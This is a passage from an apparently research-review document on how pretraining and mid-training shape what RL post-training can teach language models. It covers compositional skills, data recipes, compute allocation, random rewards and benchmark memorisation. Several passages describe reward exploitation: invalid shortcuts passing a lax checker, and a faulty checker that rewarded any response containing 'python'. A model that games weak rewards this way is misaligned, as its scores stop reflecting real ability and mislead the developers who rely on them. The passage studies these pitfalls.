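The researchers tested this with four artificial systems based on codes, rotors, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube. In the rotor system, each state has three letters, and the model combines two states by adding their letters position by position, with A as 0 and Z as 25, wrapping around after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Training covered only single operations, and the test problems chained two to five. They ran 100 steps of GRPO on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

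Before RL, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After RL, they solved 22.6% of these problems on at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. The product of the step accuracies also correlated fairly strongly with accuracy on the whole problem (0.69 to 0.96).

RL never used the longer problems, so it can't have raised accuracy by reinforcing rare solutions to them. The improvement must have spread from the single operations. Some of these gains might still have looked like ordinary amplification in a test that allowed more attempts per problem, since a model with the 0.24% success rate from the example would solve the problem within 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time.

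This result seems to clash with the string experiment, where RL on single functions hardly helped with pairs. By the product formula, a model that is right about 90% of the time on one function should solve 0.9² = 81% of pairs, but Yuan and colleagues measured less than 25%. The formula assumes that the model attempts all the steps in the right order. Without that assumption, it needs another factor:

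P(correct) = P(right plan) × P(step 1) × … × P(step M).

For the string model, P(right plan) on pairs was at most about 0.25/0.81, or 31%. This agrees with the analysis of its failures, most of which involved ignoring or misreading the composition rather than getting a function wrong.

The algebra problems probably required less planning, because each one repeats the same kind of operation across an expression. The string model, by contrast, had just trained on responses that dealt with one function at a time, which may have taught it to stop after one. RL on single steps should help when the model already knows how to combine them and fails mostly because it gets individual steps wrong.

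Losses in accuracy on single steps also compound. Wang and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma became worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen declined much less. If accuracy on each step falls from 95% to 85%, success on a five-step problem drops from 77% to 44%.

### Compressing several steps into one

In all of these experiments, a solution after RL still consists of steps the model already knew. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked for steps of a kind the model had never seen. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything in its training data.

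The language has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one, two or three particular strings. For instance, a can expand into qs, q into nd, and s into iq. A contraction does the opposite and replaces a string with its letter. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions. For RL, the model received a long word and had to reduce it to a given letter, such as ndiq to a:

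ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model could shorten this in two ways. A parallel contraction carries out independent contractions at once, as in ndiq → qs. A macro contraction merges successive ones, as in qiq → a. Neither kind appeared in pretraining.

Responses were limited to 256 tokens. Only problems at the easiest of the five difficulty levels could be solved one contraction at a time within that limit, so the model had to compress its steps to solve the rest. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem, but the RL-trained model solved problems within 16 attempts. RL first made single contractions more reliable. The model then began to compress steps, and later reused a stable set of compressed steps.

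The token limit makes this weaker evidence that RL made new problems solvable. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems one contraction at a time, just as higher limits helped the starting checkpoints that Yang tested. The compressed steps are stronger evidence, because the researchers could check that they were valid and absent from pretraining.

### Why imitation of successes fell short

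Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model with RFT on the same problems. The model improved early, then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. These were possible because the reward checked only the format and the final letter, not whether each step followed the rules.

GRPO had the same reward but could compare right and wrong answers. Take a group of G rollouts, n of them correct. Suppose a particular shortcut appears in k⁺ of the correct ones and k⁻ of the incorrect ones. Adding up the advantages shows that GRPO makes the shortcut more common or rarer according to the sign of

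k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and a shortcut appears in one of the correct rollouts and both failures. Its rate among correct rollouts minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes it rarer. RFT discards the failures, which leaves the shortcut in half of its training examples, and trains the model to imitate it. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would move the model in the same direction. They differ because the groups are small and RFT repeatedly copies whatever happens to be in a successful response.

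RFT also did badly in the string experiment. After several rounds of training on pairs, the model solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% after RL. Misleading successes may have contributed here too. Since func_16 only removes repeats, it leaves "abc" unchanged, and a response that ignores it in func_15(func_16("abc")) is still correct. RFT would train the model to copy that response. GRPO would also learn from wrong answers caused by ignoring a function. Copying such responses would explain why more than half of the RFT model's responses on chains of three still ignored the composition, though the experiment did not isolate this cause.

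### What pretraining had to contain

The pretrained model also needed to have seen single contractions often enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a weight ρ that set how strongly the pretraining data favoured contractions. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, the next step is a contraction 25% of the time when ρ is 1 and 57% of the time when ρ is 4. Compressed steps never reliably appeared during RL when ρ was low, whereas they appeared earlier and more often when it was higher.

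A higher ρ makes contractions both more common and more likely to follow one another. To separate the two effects, the researchers created a data set with about as many contractions as when ρ is 2, but fewer in a row. RL on the resulting model went much as it did when ρ was 1. Frequent contractions were therefore not enough; they had to appear in chains, presumably because a macro contraction compresses a chain that the model already tends to produce.

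These chains exposed the model to some examples of one contraction leading to another, though they were not worked solutions, because the steps were random rather than chosen to reach a target. The two-part problems in the arithmetic experiment may have played a similar role.

### Compressed steps in a larger model

The final experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values through gates such as AND and OR. Their example includes exclusive or, written ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. To simplify A ⊕ (B ⊕ B), a model working one gate at a time would first find that B ⊕ B is always false and then reduce A ⊕ false to A, whereas a macro step goes directly from the full expression to A.

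The researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens. SFT taught the model what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time, but none of the macro steps in the table below. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens. The fine-tuned checkpoint solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within this limit without compression, but it rarely solved the others even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per circuit, the model solved 27 of 40 circuits that required compressing one line, 20 of 40 that required compressing two, 6 of 40 that required three and 4 of 40 that required four. A program checked every step of these solutions and found no invalid steps.

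The researchers also counted how often the model used particular macro steps on new circuits where they applied. (∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".)

| Macro step | Required during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The names of the variables changed from one circuit to the next, so the model had not just memorised strings. It also transferred the idea to the third step, which resembles the first two because the part in brackets always has the same value. It never used the fourth step, which works for a different reason.

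Abdulsalam and colleagues criticise the string experiment because a large pretrained model may already know many patterns of composition, which makes it hard to tell whether RL created new patterns or amplified existing ones. Their circuit test is open to the same objection, since Qwen3-4B has almost certainly seen Boolean algebra in pretraining. Once SFT had taught it what the gates do, it could have recognised familiar laws despite the unfamiliar tokens. The model they trained from scratch avoids this problem, but it is far from a real language model.

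### What counts as new

Part of the disagreement between these studies is about the word "new":

| Study | What would count as new | What the model had before RL |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | A way of combining existing skills that solves previously unsolvable problems | Single functions and some correct pairs |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | A reasoning pattern that the model had not learned before RL | Forward and backward reasoning, with or without two-part problems |
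| Qu | Complete solutions that were absent or extremely rare become findable, using primitives the model had already mastered | Both operations, with or without compositions |
| Wang and colleagues | A success rate of at least 12.5% on a problem with no successes in 128 attempts | Some ability at single operations |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | A valid compressed procedure that the model did not practically produce before | Single contractions, some of them in chains |

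These definitions can give different answers for the same result. Gemma's rise from 0% to 47.6% counts as new if the test is whether complete solutions went from extremely rare to common. But the model had already solved six training problems, so one could equally say that RL amplified an existing ability. Yuan and colleagues regard the extension from two functions to four as a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues would class it as an improvement to an existing one.

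The experiments also differ in where the first successful composition came from, which is a question of fact rather than definition. In the string experiment, it was already among the model's samples. In the arithmetic and digit experiments, researchers usually had to supply examples, and Gemma found its own only because a few training problems happened to be easy enough for it to solve. The algebra models didn't need a first example during training because they could apparently already chain operations and lacked only accuracy. None of these experiments shows ordinary RL teaching a model to combine skills on a task where it could neither sample a correct combination nor transfer the ability from other problems.

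## How pretraining and mid-training create the prior

RL builds on skills and occasional successes that a model already has, so earlier training has to supply them. Qwen usually gains more than Llama from RL on mathematics. Comparing the two can suggest what Llama's earlier training lacked, but it can't show which differences matter.

### What a comparison of model families can show

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts Qwen2.5's pretraining at 18 trillion tokens and Llama 3.2's at 9 trillion. The Qwen2.5-Math models were trained on another trillion tokens of mathematics. The developers have not released the training text, so outsiders can't count the worked solutions in it or the benchmark problems that some Qwen models appear to have memorised.

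Some of Rahman and colleagues' results point to the training data rather than the design of the models. They replaced a share of the correct answers used for RL with wrong ones. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama's results declined once half were wrong. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, Qwen's results also declined at 50%. A general property of Qwen models can't explain this, because their advantage disappeared on the puzzles.

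A proper test of how training data affects the prior keeps the model the same and changes the data. Researchers have done this by continuing to train a released model, or by pretraining small models from scratch on text they chose.

### Repairing Llama with mid-training

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first ran the same GRPO training on the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They used moderately difficult math problems, 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer and its scores rose. Llama began to start its responses with a boxed answer, then repeat itself until it reached the token limit. Its scores improved only slightly on most tests and fell on GSM8K.

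The coarse reward probably contributed to this failure, because rewarding a lucky guess on the first line also reinforces every repetition after it. The run had no KL penalty to counter this.

Wang and colleagues then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different data before repeating the RL:

| Mid-training data | Effect on later RL |
|---|---|
| Web pages from FineMath | Small gain; the repetition remained |
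| Web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro | Large gain |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro and 10% short worked solutions | No further gain |
| The same, with 1% instruction-following data added | Better after 200 steps, with steadier response lengths |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro and 10% long reasoning | Large further gain, then sudden drops |
| The same, with 1% instruction-following data added | Better after 150 steps, but performance still declined |

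FineMath's poor showing is relative, since it had more than doubled Llama's score after RL in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Long reasoning helped most but also made training unstable, because responses suddenly grew to the length limit. Wang and colleagues fixed this with two changes to the RL. They used a prompt that told the model to think first and then box its answer, which made responses grow more gradually. They also raised the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 after 200 steps and 8,192 after 320. With both changes, performance kept improving for all 400 steps.

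Part of the benefit of longer mid-training showed up only after RL. Checkpoints mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mathematical web pages scored about the same on ordinary tests before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it.

For the final recipe, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, at a constant learning rate. They then made three versions, each with another 20 billion tokens at a falling learning rate. In each version, 30% of this extra data consisted of worked problems, with long reasoning, short solutions or both. These are the scores of the 3B models before RL:

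| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.5% | 7.4% | 10.6% |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0% | 22.4% | 21.7% |
| Long version | 56.1% | 25.8% | 23.5% |
| Short version | 63.3% | 31.4% | 25.5% |
| Version with both | 64.4% | 30.8% | 27.3% |

The long version had the lowest score of the three before RL, but it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B throughout RL training. The other two finished slightly behind, especially on hard benchmarks. Among the 1B models, however, the long version was slightly worse than the others, so long reasoning may help only when a model is large enough to use it.

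These experiments show that changing Llama's training data can improve its response to RL, but they don't show that Qwen's advantage comes from its training data. Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with the tests, since Wang and colleagues preferred question sets that resembled GSM8K and competition mathematics because these led to better results after RL. Some of the long reasoning examples came from DeepSeek's models, so the recipe included some distillation as well as more mathematics.

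### Mathematical text and worked reasoning

Rahman and colleagues separated these two ingredients in a study of RL with poor supervision, where the results depend more on the model's prior. In one test, RL used only eight training problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model, took 302 steps to come within 1% of its own highest reward and gained 29.7 points.

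Llama's fast progress on the training problems looks like memorisation. A language model judged whether the working in each correct response supported the answer, and Llama's working supported it much less often than Qwen's. Llama's responses varied more than Qwen's, so lack of variety was not the problem.

Rahman and colleagues then prepared four versions of Llama-3.2-3B. They trained one copy of the base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and left another unchanged. They then made two versions of each copy by SFT on the same 43,500 problems, one with long written reasoning and the other with only the final solutions. Finally, they ran RL under three conditions: with eight training problems, with 70% of the training answers wrong, and with no answer key. When there was no answer key, they rewarded whichever answer was most common among the model's own responses.

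| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong answers | No answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on solutions | No real gain | No real gain | No real gain |
| SFT on reasoning | Modest gain | No real gain | Modest gain |
| Extra mathematics, SFT on solutions | No real gain | Modest gain | No real gain |
| Extra mathematics, SFT on reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

They conclude that the extra mathematics made Llama respond to RL more like Qwen. The table supports a narrower claim, because 52 billion tokens of mathematics helped little without the reasoning examples. SFT on only about one billion tokens of reasoning helped by itself in two of the three conditions. Similarly, Gandhi and colleagues found that continued pretraining helped Llama far more on Countdown when the text showed reasoning behaviours. Both studies used small Llama models, though, and the extra mathematics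 might have been more useful by itself with ordinary supervision.

### Mid-training on other models

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found similar benefits beyond Llama. They mid-trained seven base models from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens. Mid-training and RL together raised the models' average scores across six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. For most of the base models, RL without mid-training left AIME scores near zero.

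The choice of text for mid-training mattered more than the choice of problems for RL. When the mid-training data included science, RL raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, by 17 to 28 points. Changing the mix of subjects in RL made less than two points' difference. Runwal and colleagues also compared the models' weights and found that mid-training changed over 90% of them, while RL changed about 5%. RL changed the weights in much the same pattern with or without mid-training, but it worked well only after mid-training.

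More mid-training can also do harm. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), any amount of mid-training by imitation lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average score. Adding RL during mid-training then raised the score slightly above its original level. Llama3-8B, by contrast, reached higher rewards in its final RL stage after more RL during mid-training.

A model that scores higher after mid-training and RL hasn't necessarily gained more from RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-trained model scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, before GRPO, and the original model scored 61.2%. After 20 steps of GRPO, they scored 63.0% and 60.4%. RL raised neither score, so the lead came from mid-training, and the run was too short to tell whether mid-training would also increase the gain from RL.

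The extra text can come from the model itself rather than a stronger one. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) had models write several solutions to each GSM8K question, guided by different problem-solving heuristics, and then trained them on those solutions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both generally did better with this training followed by RL than with RL alone. This suggests that training on varied methods can improve a prior without adding outside knowledge.

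### Problems at the edge of competence

Part of a released model's pretraining is always unknown. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining 100-million-parameter models entirely on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A program generates each problem by building a network of quantities that depend on each other and turning it into a story. For example, a zoo might have six lions and two more elephants than lions, so finding the total takes two operations (6 + 2 = 8 and 6 + 8 = 14). The same network could also describe teachers in schools. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as correct only if every step was right, which practically rules out lucky guesses.

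In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO separately on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20 operations.

On problems as short as those in pretraining, all four runs improved pass@1, but none improved pass@128. On longer problems, RL on problems with 11–14 operations consistently improved pass@128, by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard. Zhang and colleagues say that problems with 11–14 operations lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but succeeds often enough for RL to learn from.

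This could explain why Yue and colleagues saw so little improvement in pass@k on standard mathematics, which pretraining covers well, while Sun and colleagues saw a large improvement on invented puzzles. The RL data stopped at 14 operations, so the improvement at 15 to 20 is further evidence that practice on some problems can make others solvable.

### How much exposure is enough

The second experiment tested whether RL can help a model apply a skill in an unfamiliar setting. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations set in one kind of story. It also included a small, varying share of problems set in a second kind of story, all with two operations. RL then used equal shares of both kinds, with 2 to 20 operations.

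When the second story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve problems set in that story. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The model had already learned to reason in long chains from the first story, so it needed only the basic skills in the second.

The 1% figure is unlikely to be a general rule. In a pretraining run of 10 billion tokens, it amounts to about 100 million tokens, or one per model parameter. A larger model trained on trillions of tokens might need a far smaller share. The threshold in these results could also be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%.

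### Dividing compute between mid-training and RL

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to spend a fixed amount of compute after pretraining. They estimated the cost of RL in equivalent mid-training tokens as

(5/3) × N × r × L,

where N is the number of problems sampled, r = 6 is the number of rollouts for each and L = 2,048 is the length in tokens. One problem in RL therefore costs as much as mid-training on 20,480 tokens.

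Five versions of the model were trained with 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the budget going to RL and the rest to mid-training. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that length, the 20% RL version had the best pass@1, and mid-training alone also beat the 80% and 100% RL versions. On harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, 80% RL worked better, and combining the stages beat RL alone by 10.8%.

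The comparison gave mid-training and RL the same compute but different information. Mid-training showed the model complete solutions, while RL only checked the model's own attempts. Where nobody has written good solutions, a developer may have to use more RL than these results suggest.

### Starting RL during pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how early in pretraining RL can begin to work. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then ran GRPO on these checkpoints, with and without SFT first.

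After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule of thumb for a model of this size is roughly 20 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well on GSM8K as SFT followed by RL, when SFT used one solution per problem.

The 18%, like the other results for early checkpoints, is the best of four RL runs with different random seeds, according to the accompanying blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026). Some seeds brought no improvement. In one failed run, the reward on training problems rose almost exactly as in a successful run, but on new problems the model received little more than the small reward for correct formatting. Its pass@32 on GSM8K also fell. The model may have memorised answers to the training problems, much as Llama seems to have done with eight. After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the results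 depended less heavily on the seed.

RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems. It improved scores by 5–10%, but the model never caught up with versions that had SFT. To make RL more effective, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a four-billion-parameter model on the same text. It scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from it. They also pretrained another one-billion-parameter model with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning. This model gained much more from RL, and RL now matched SFT.

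Adding data also took less compute than enlarging the model. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the larger model needed over three times as much as the small one with more data. However, over a billion of the extra tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems. The experiment therefore shows the value of text close to the target task, and extra text on general mathematics might have helped less.

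### Whether pass@k predicts the result

Bansal and colleagues propose a checkpoint's pass@k, which takes little compute to measure, as an indicator of whether RL will work. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k on GSM8K or MATH generally had a higher pass@k after RL. The indicator is useful but incomplete, because it could not have distinguished the failed and successful runs with different seeds, which started from the same checkpoint. A high score after RL can also come more from a strong starting point than from a large gain, as it did with the four-billion-parameter model.

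They also found that RL without SFT improved both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL after SFT improved pass@1 but slightly reduced pass@32. They blame SFT for the narrowing that others attribute to RL. SFT can't be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues saw RL reduce coverage in Qwen base models without a separate SFT stage. In that study, the pass@k curves of the base and RL models often crossed only after dozens or hundreds of attempts, so a test that stopped at 32 attempts might have missed a later loss.

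### Predicting the returns to RL in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how pretraining affects the gain from additional RL. This takes many complete training runs, so they used chess, which small models can play reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. SFT then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, the models attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward only if they found every move of the solution.

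From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they derived a formula for the share of puzzles a model solves at the first attempt:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the model's loss on games it has not seen, N is its number of parameters, and T is its number of pretraining tokens. C is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term, f(L), is the score after the reference amount of RL. In the second term, g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If g is 5 points, ten times the compute adds 5 points and a hundred times adds 10.

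Pretraining affected both terms. Models with a lower loss scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 after a small amount of RL and 0.99 after a large amount. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between g and the logarithm of T. Model size had a weaker effect on the rate of improvement, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding for mathematics.

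Loss probably predicted the results so well because every model was trained on the same kind of games. Loss would be a poor way to compare models trained on different text, and Chen and colleagues' experiment on graph problems shows that it can fall while coverage gets worse. The formula also fails once a model solves nearly all the puzzles, because little room for improvement remains.

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL depended on the total budget. For models with 20 million parameters, RL's share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A longer RL run could not make up for weak pretraining when the budget was small, but further pretraining had diminishing returns at larger budgets.

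These figures are for pass@1. RL hardly changed pass@16 in the larger models, and extra pretraining often improved it more. Shen and colleagues looked at individual moves to find out why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move that had a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These gains and losses partly cancel out, which would keep pass@16 nearly flat.

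Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a one-billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems. They took 14 checkpoints from a single pretraining run, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL. Lower loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster.

### Mixing the stages

Developers don't have to finish one kind of training before they start the next. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that RL with rewards of 0 and 1 can take the same form as pretraining. If p is the model's success rate on a problem, then

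∇ log p = E[∇ log π(y | x)], with y drawn from the model's correct responses.

The right-hand side is the gradient for imitating a response, averaged over the model's own correct answers. RL that maximises log p therefore trains the model to imitate those answers, just as pretraining trains it to imitate text, and one training batch can contain both kinds of data.

This objective also gives more weight to hard problems than the usual one, which weights each problem by p. With N rollouts, the weight becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one success. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 16 rollouts give a weight of about 0.15 instead of 0.01. The weight is still zero if p is zero, so the model still needs some chance of solving the problem.

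Song and colleagues tested the idea on reasoning puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model pretrained from scratch on 20 billion tokens. They also had 510 million tokens of worked solutions. In the usual sequential runs, the model trained on these solutions between pretraining and RL, while in the mixed runs it trained on them during the last part of pretraining and throughout RL. With the same total compute, the best mixed runs had higher pass@1 and pass@16 than the best sequential ones.

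A likely reason is that the worked solutions keep showing the model steps that its own rollouts leave out. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by averaging the updates from RL and SFT at every step. Of the methods that used one written solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint they tested, but its pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone.

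## Random rewards and memorised benchmarks

Nearly all the RL in the previous sections used rewards that carried some information about which answers were right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took that information away. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and set each response's reward to 1 or 0 by the equivalent of a coin toss. The model's score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose from 49.4% to 70.8%. They also tried several other rewards:

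| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer before RL | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalises the unrewarded responses. With coin tosses, if most of the rewarded responses are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so the correctness of the rewarded responses doesn't explain why the coin tosses worked.

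Random rewards did not help other model families. OLMo2-7B barely changed, and Llama models got worse. A study that tested only Qwen could therefore attribute a gain to a new reward or a good reasoning prior when random rewards would also have produced it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for Qwen's gain.

### A habit of writing code

Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing code rose to as much as 95.6%.

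Shao and colleagues suggest that RL amplified the model's habit of writing code, which was already common and useful. They tested this by making the model, before RL, start every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only models that do it well. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its responses but was right less often with code (21%) than without it (40%).

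More frequent code probably explains only part of the gain. If the model had used code 95.6% of the time without becoming more accurate with or without it, it would have scored 0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%, a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half the gain from random rewards. This is a rough estimate because the model may have used code on easier problems before RL. Another test also suggests other causes. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from responses containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

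Amplifying a habit can also ruin a model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, describes an arithmetic experiment in which a faulty checker also accepted wrong responses that contained the word "python". Accuracy after RL with this checker was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound one.

### How clipping could amplify a habit

A random reward doesn't favour code over words, so something else in the training would have to. Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping rule does, and their argument has four steps.

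1. Random rewards give each response an average advantage of zero. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on a token cancel out on average.
2. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first, R, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, may no longer be 1.
3. Clipping ignores pushes that would move R further outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but keeps those that would bring it back:

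| R | Upward pushes | Downward pushes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Count | Ignored | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Count | Count | None |
| Above 1.2 | Ignored | Count | Down |

4. Common tokens can't reach the upper limit. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, the limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which is impossible. Clipping can therefore push this token up but never down. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, so clipping soon holds it back.

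The result is a slight bias towards whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes code.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably. Results varied widely between runs, and some runs still reached high scores.

### Whether the bias is large enough

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same main settings and reached a different conclusion. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

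That calculation doesn't settle the matter. The ordinary signal is random here, so most of it cancels out over time, whereas a consistent bias adds up. Over n updates, random pushes grow roughly with √n and a steady bias with n. A bias 17 times smaller could therefore catch up after about 17² = 289 updates, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps. (The true bias could also be much smaller than the bound allows.)

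The runs without clipping are stronger evidence. In Chen, Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and then trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. Clipping may make gains more likely in some setups, but it is not necessary for them.

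### Memorised problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the benchmark in pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the rest of the original question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

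With the first 60% of each problem, the results were:

| Model | Benchmark | Completed word for word | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems came out after Qwen2.5. Qwen's failure to complete them suggests that it had memorised much of MATH-500 rather than being unusually good at guessing how problems continue.

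Memorisation could also have inflated the base models' pass@k in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. Given the first 60% of each AIME 2024 problem's text, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they used, correctly completed the rest for 4 of the 30 problems. But memorisation can't explain all of their results, because the pass@k curves for the base and RL-trained models also crossed for Llama.

To test RL on problems that no model could have memorised, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. But the expressions also differ from MATH-500 problems because they involve long decimals and little mathematical reasoning, so habits other than recall that help on MATH-500 might not help here.

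Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have memorised, no alternative to correct rewards added more than 4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside Qwen and identifies layers that it links to retrieving stored answers. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards. A model could also make that change because it had learned a better method or learned to finish its response, so the criterion partly assumes the memorisation that the analysis is meant to show.

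### Gains on problems the models had not memorised

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found gains from random rewards on tasks with no sign of leakage. They used KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any of its truncated "Operation" problems word for word. They then ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

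| Model | Task | Before RL | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| | Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
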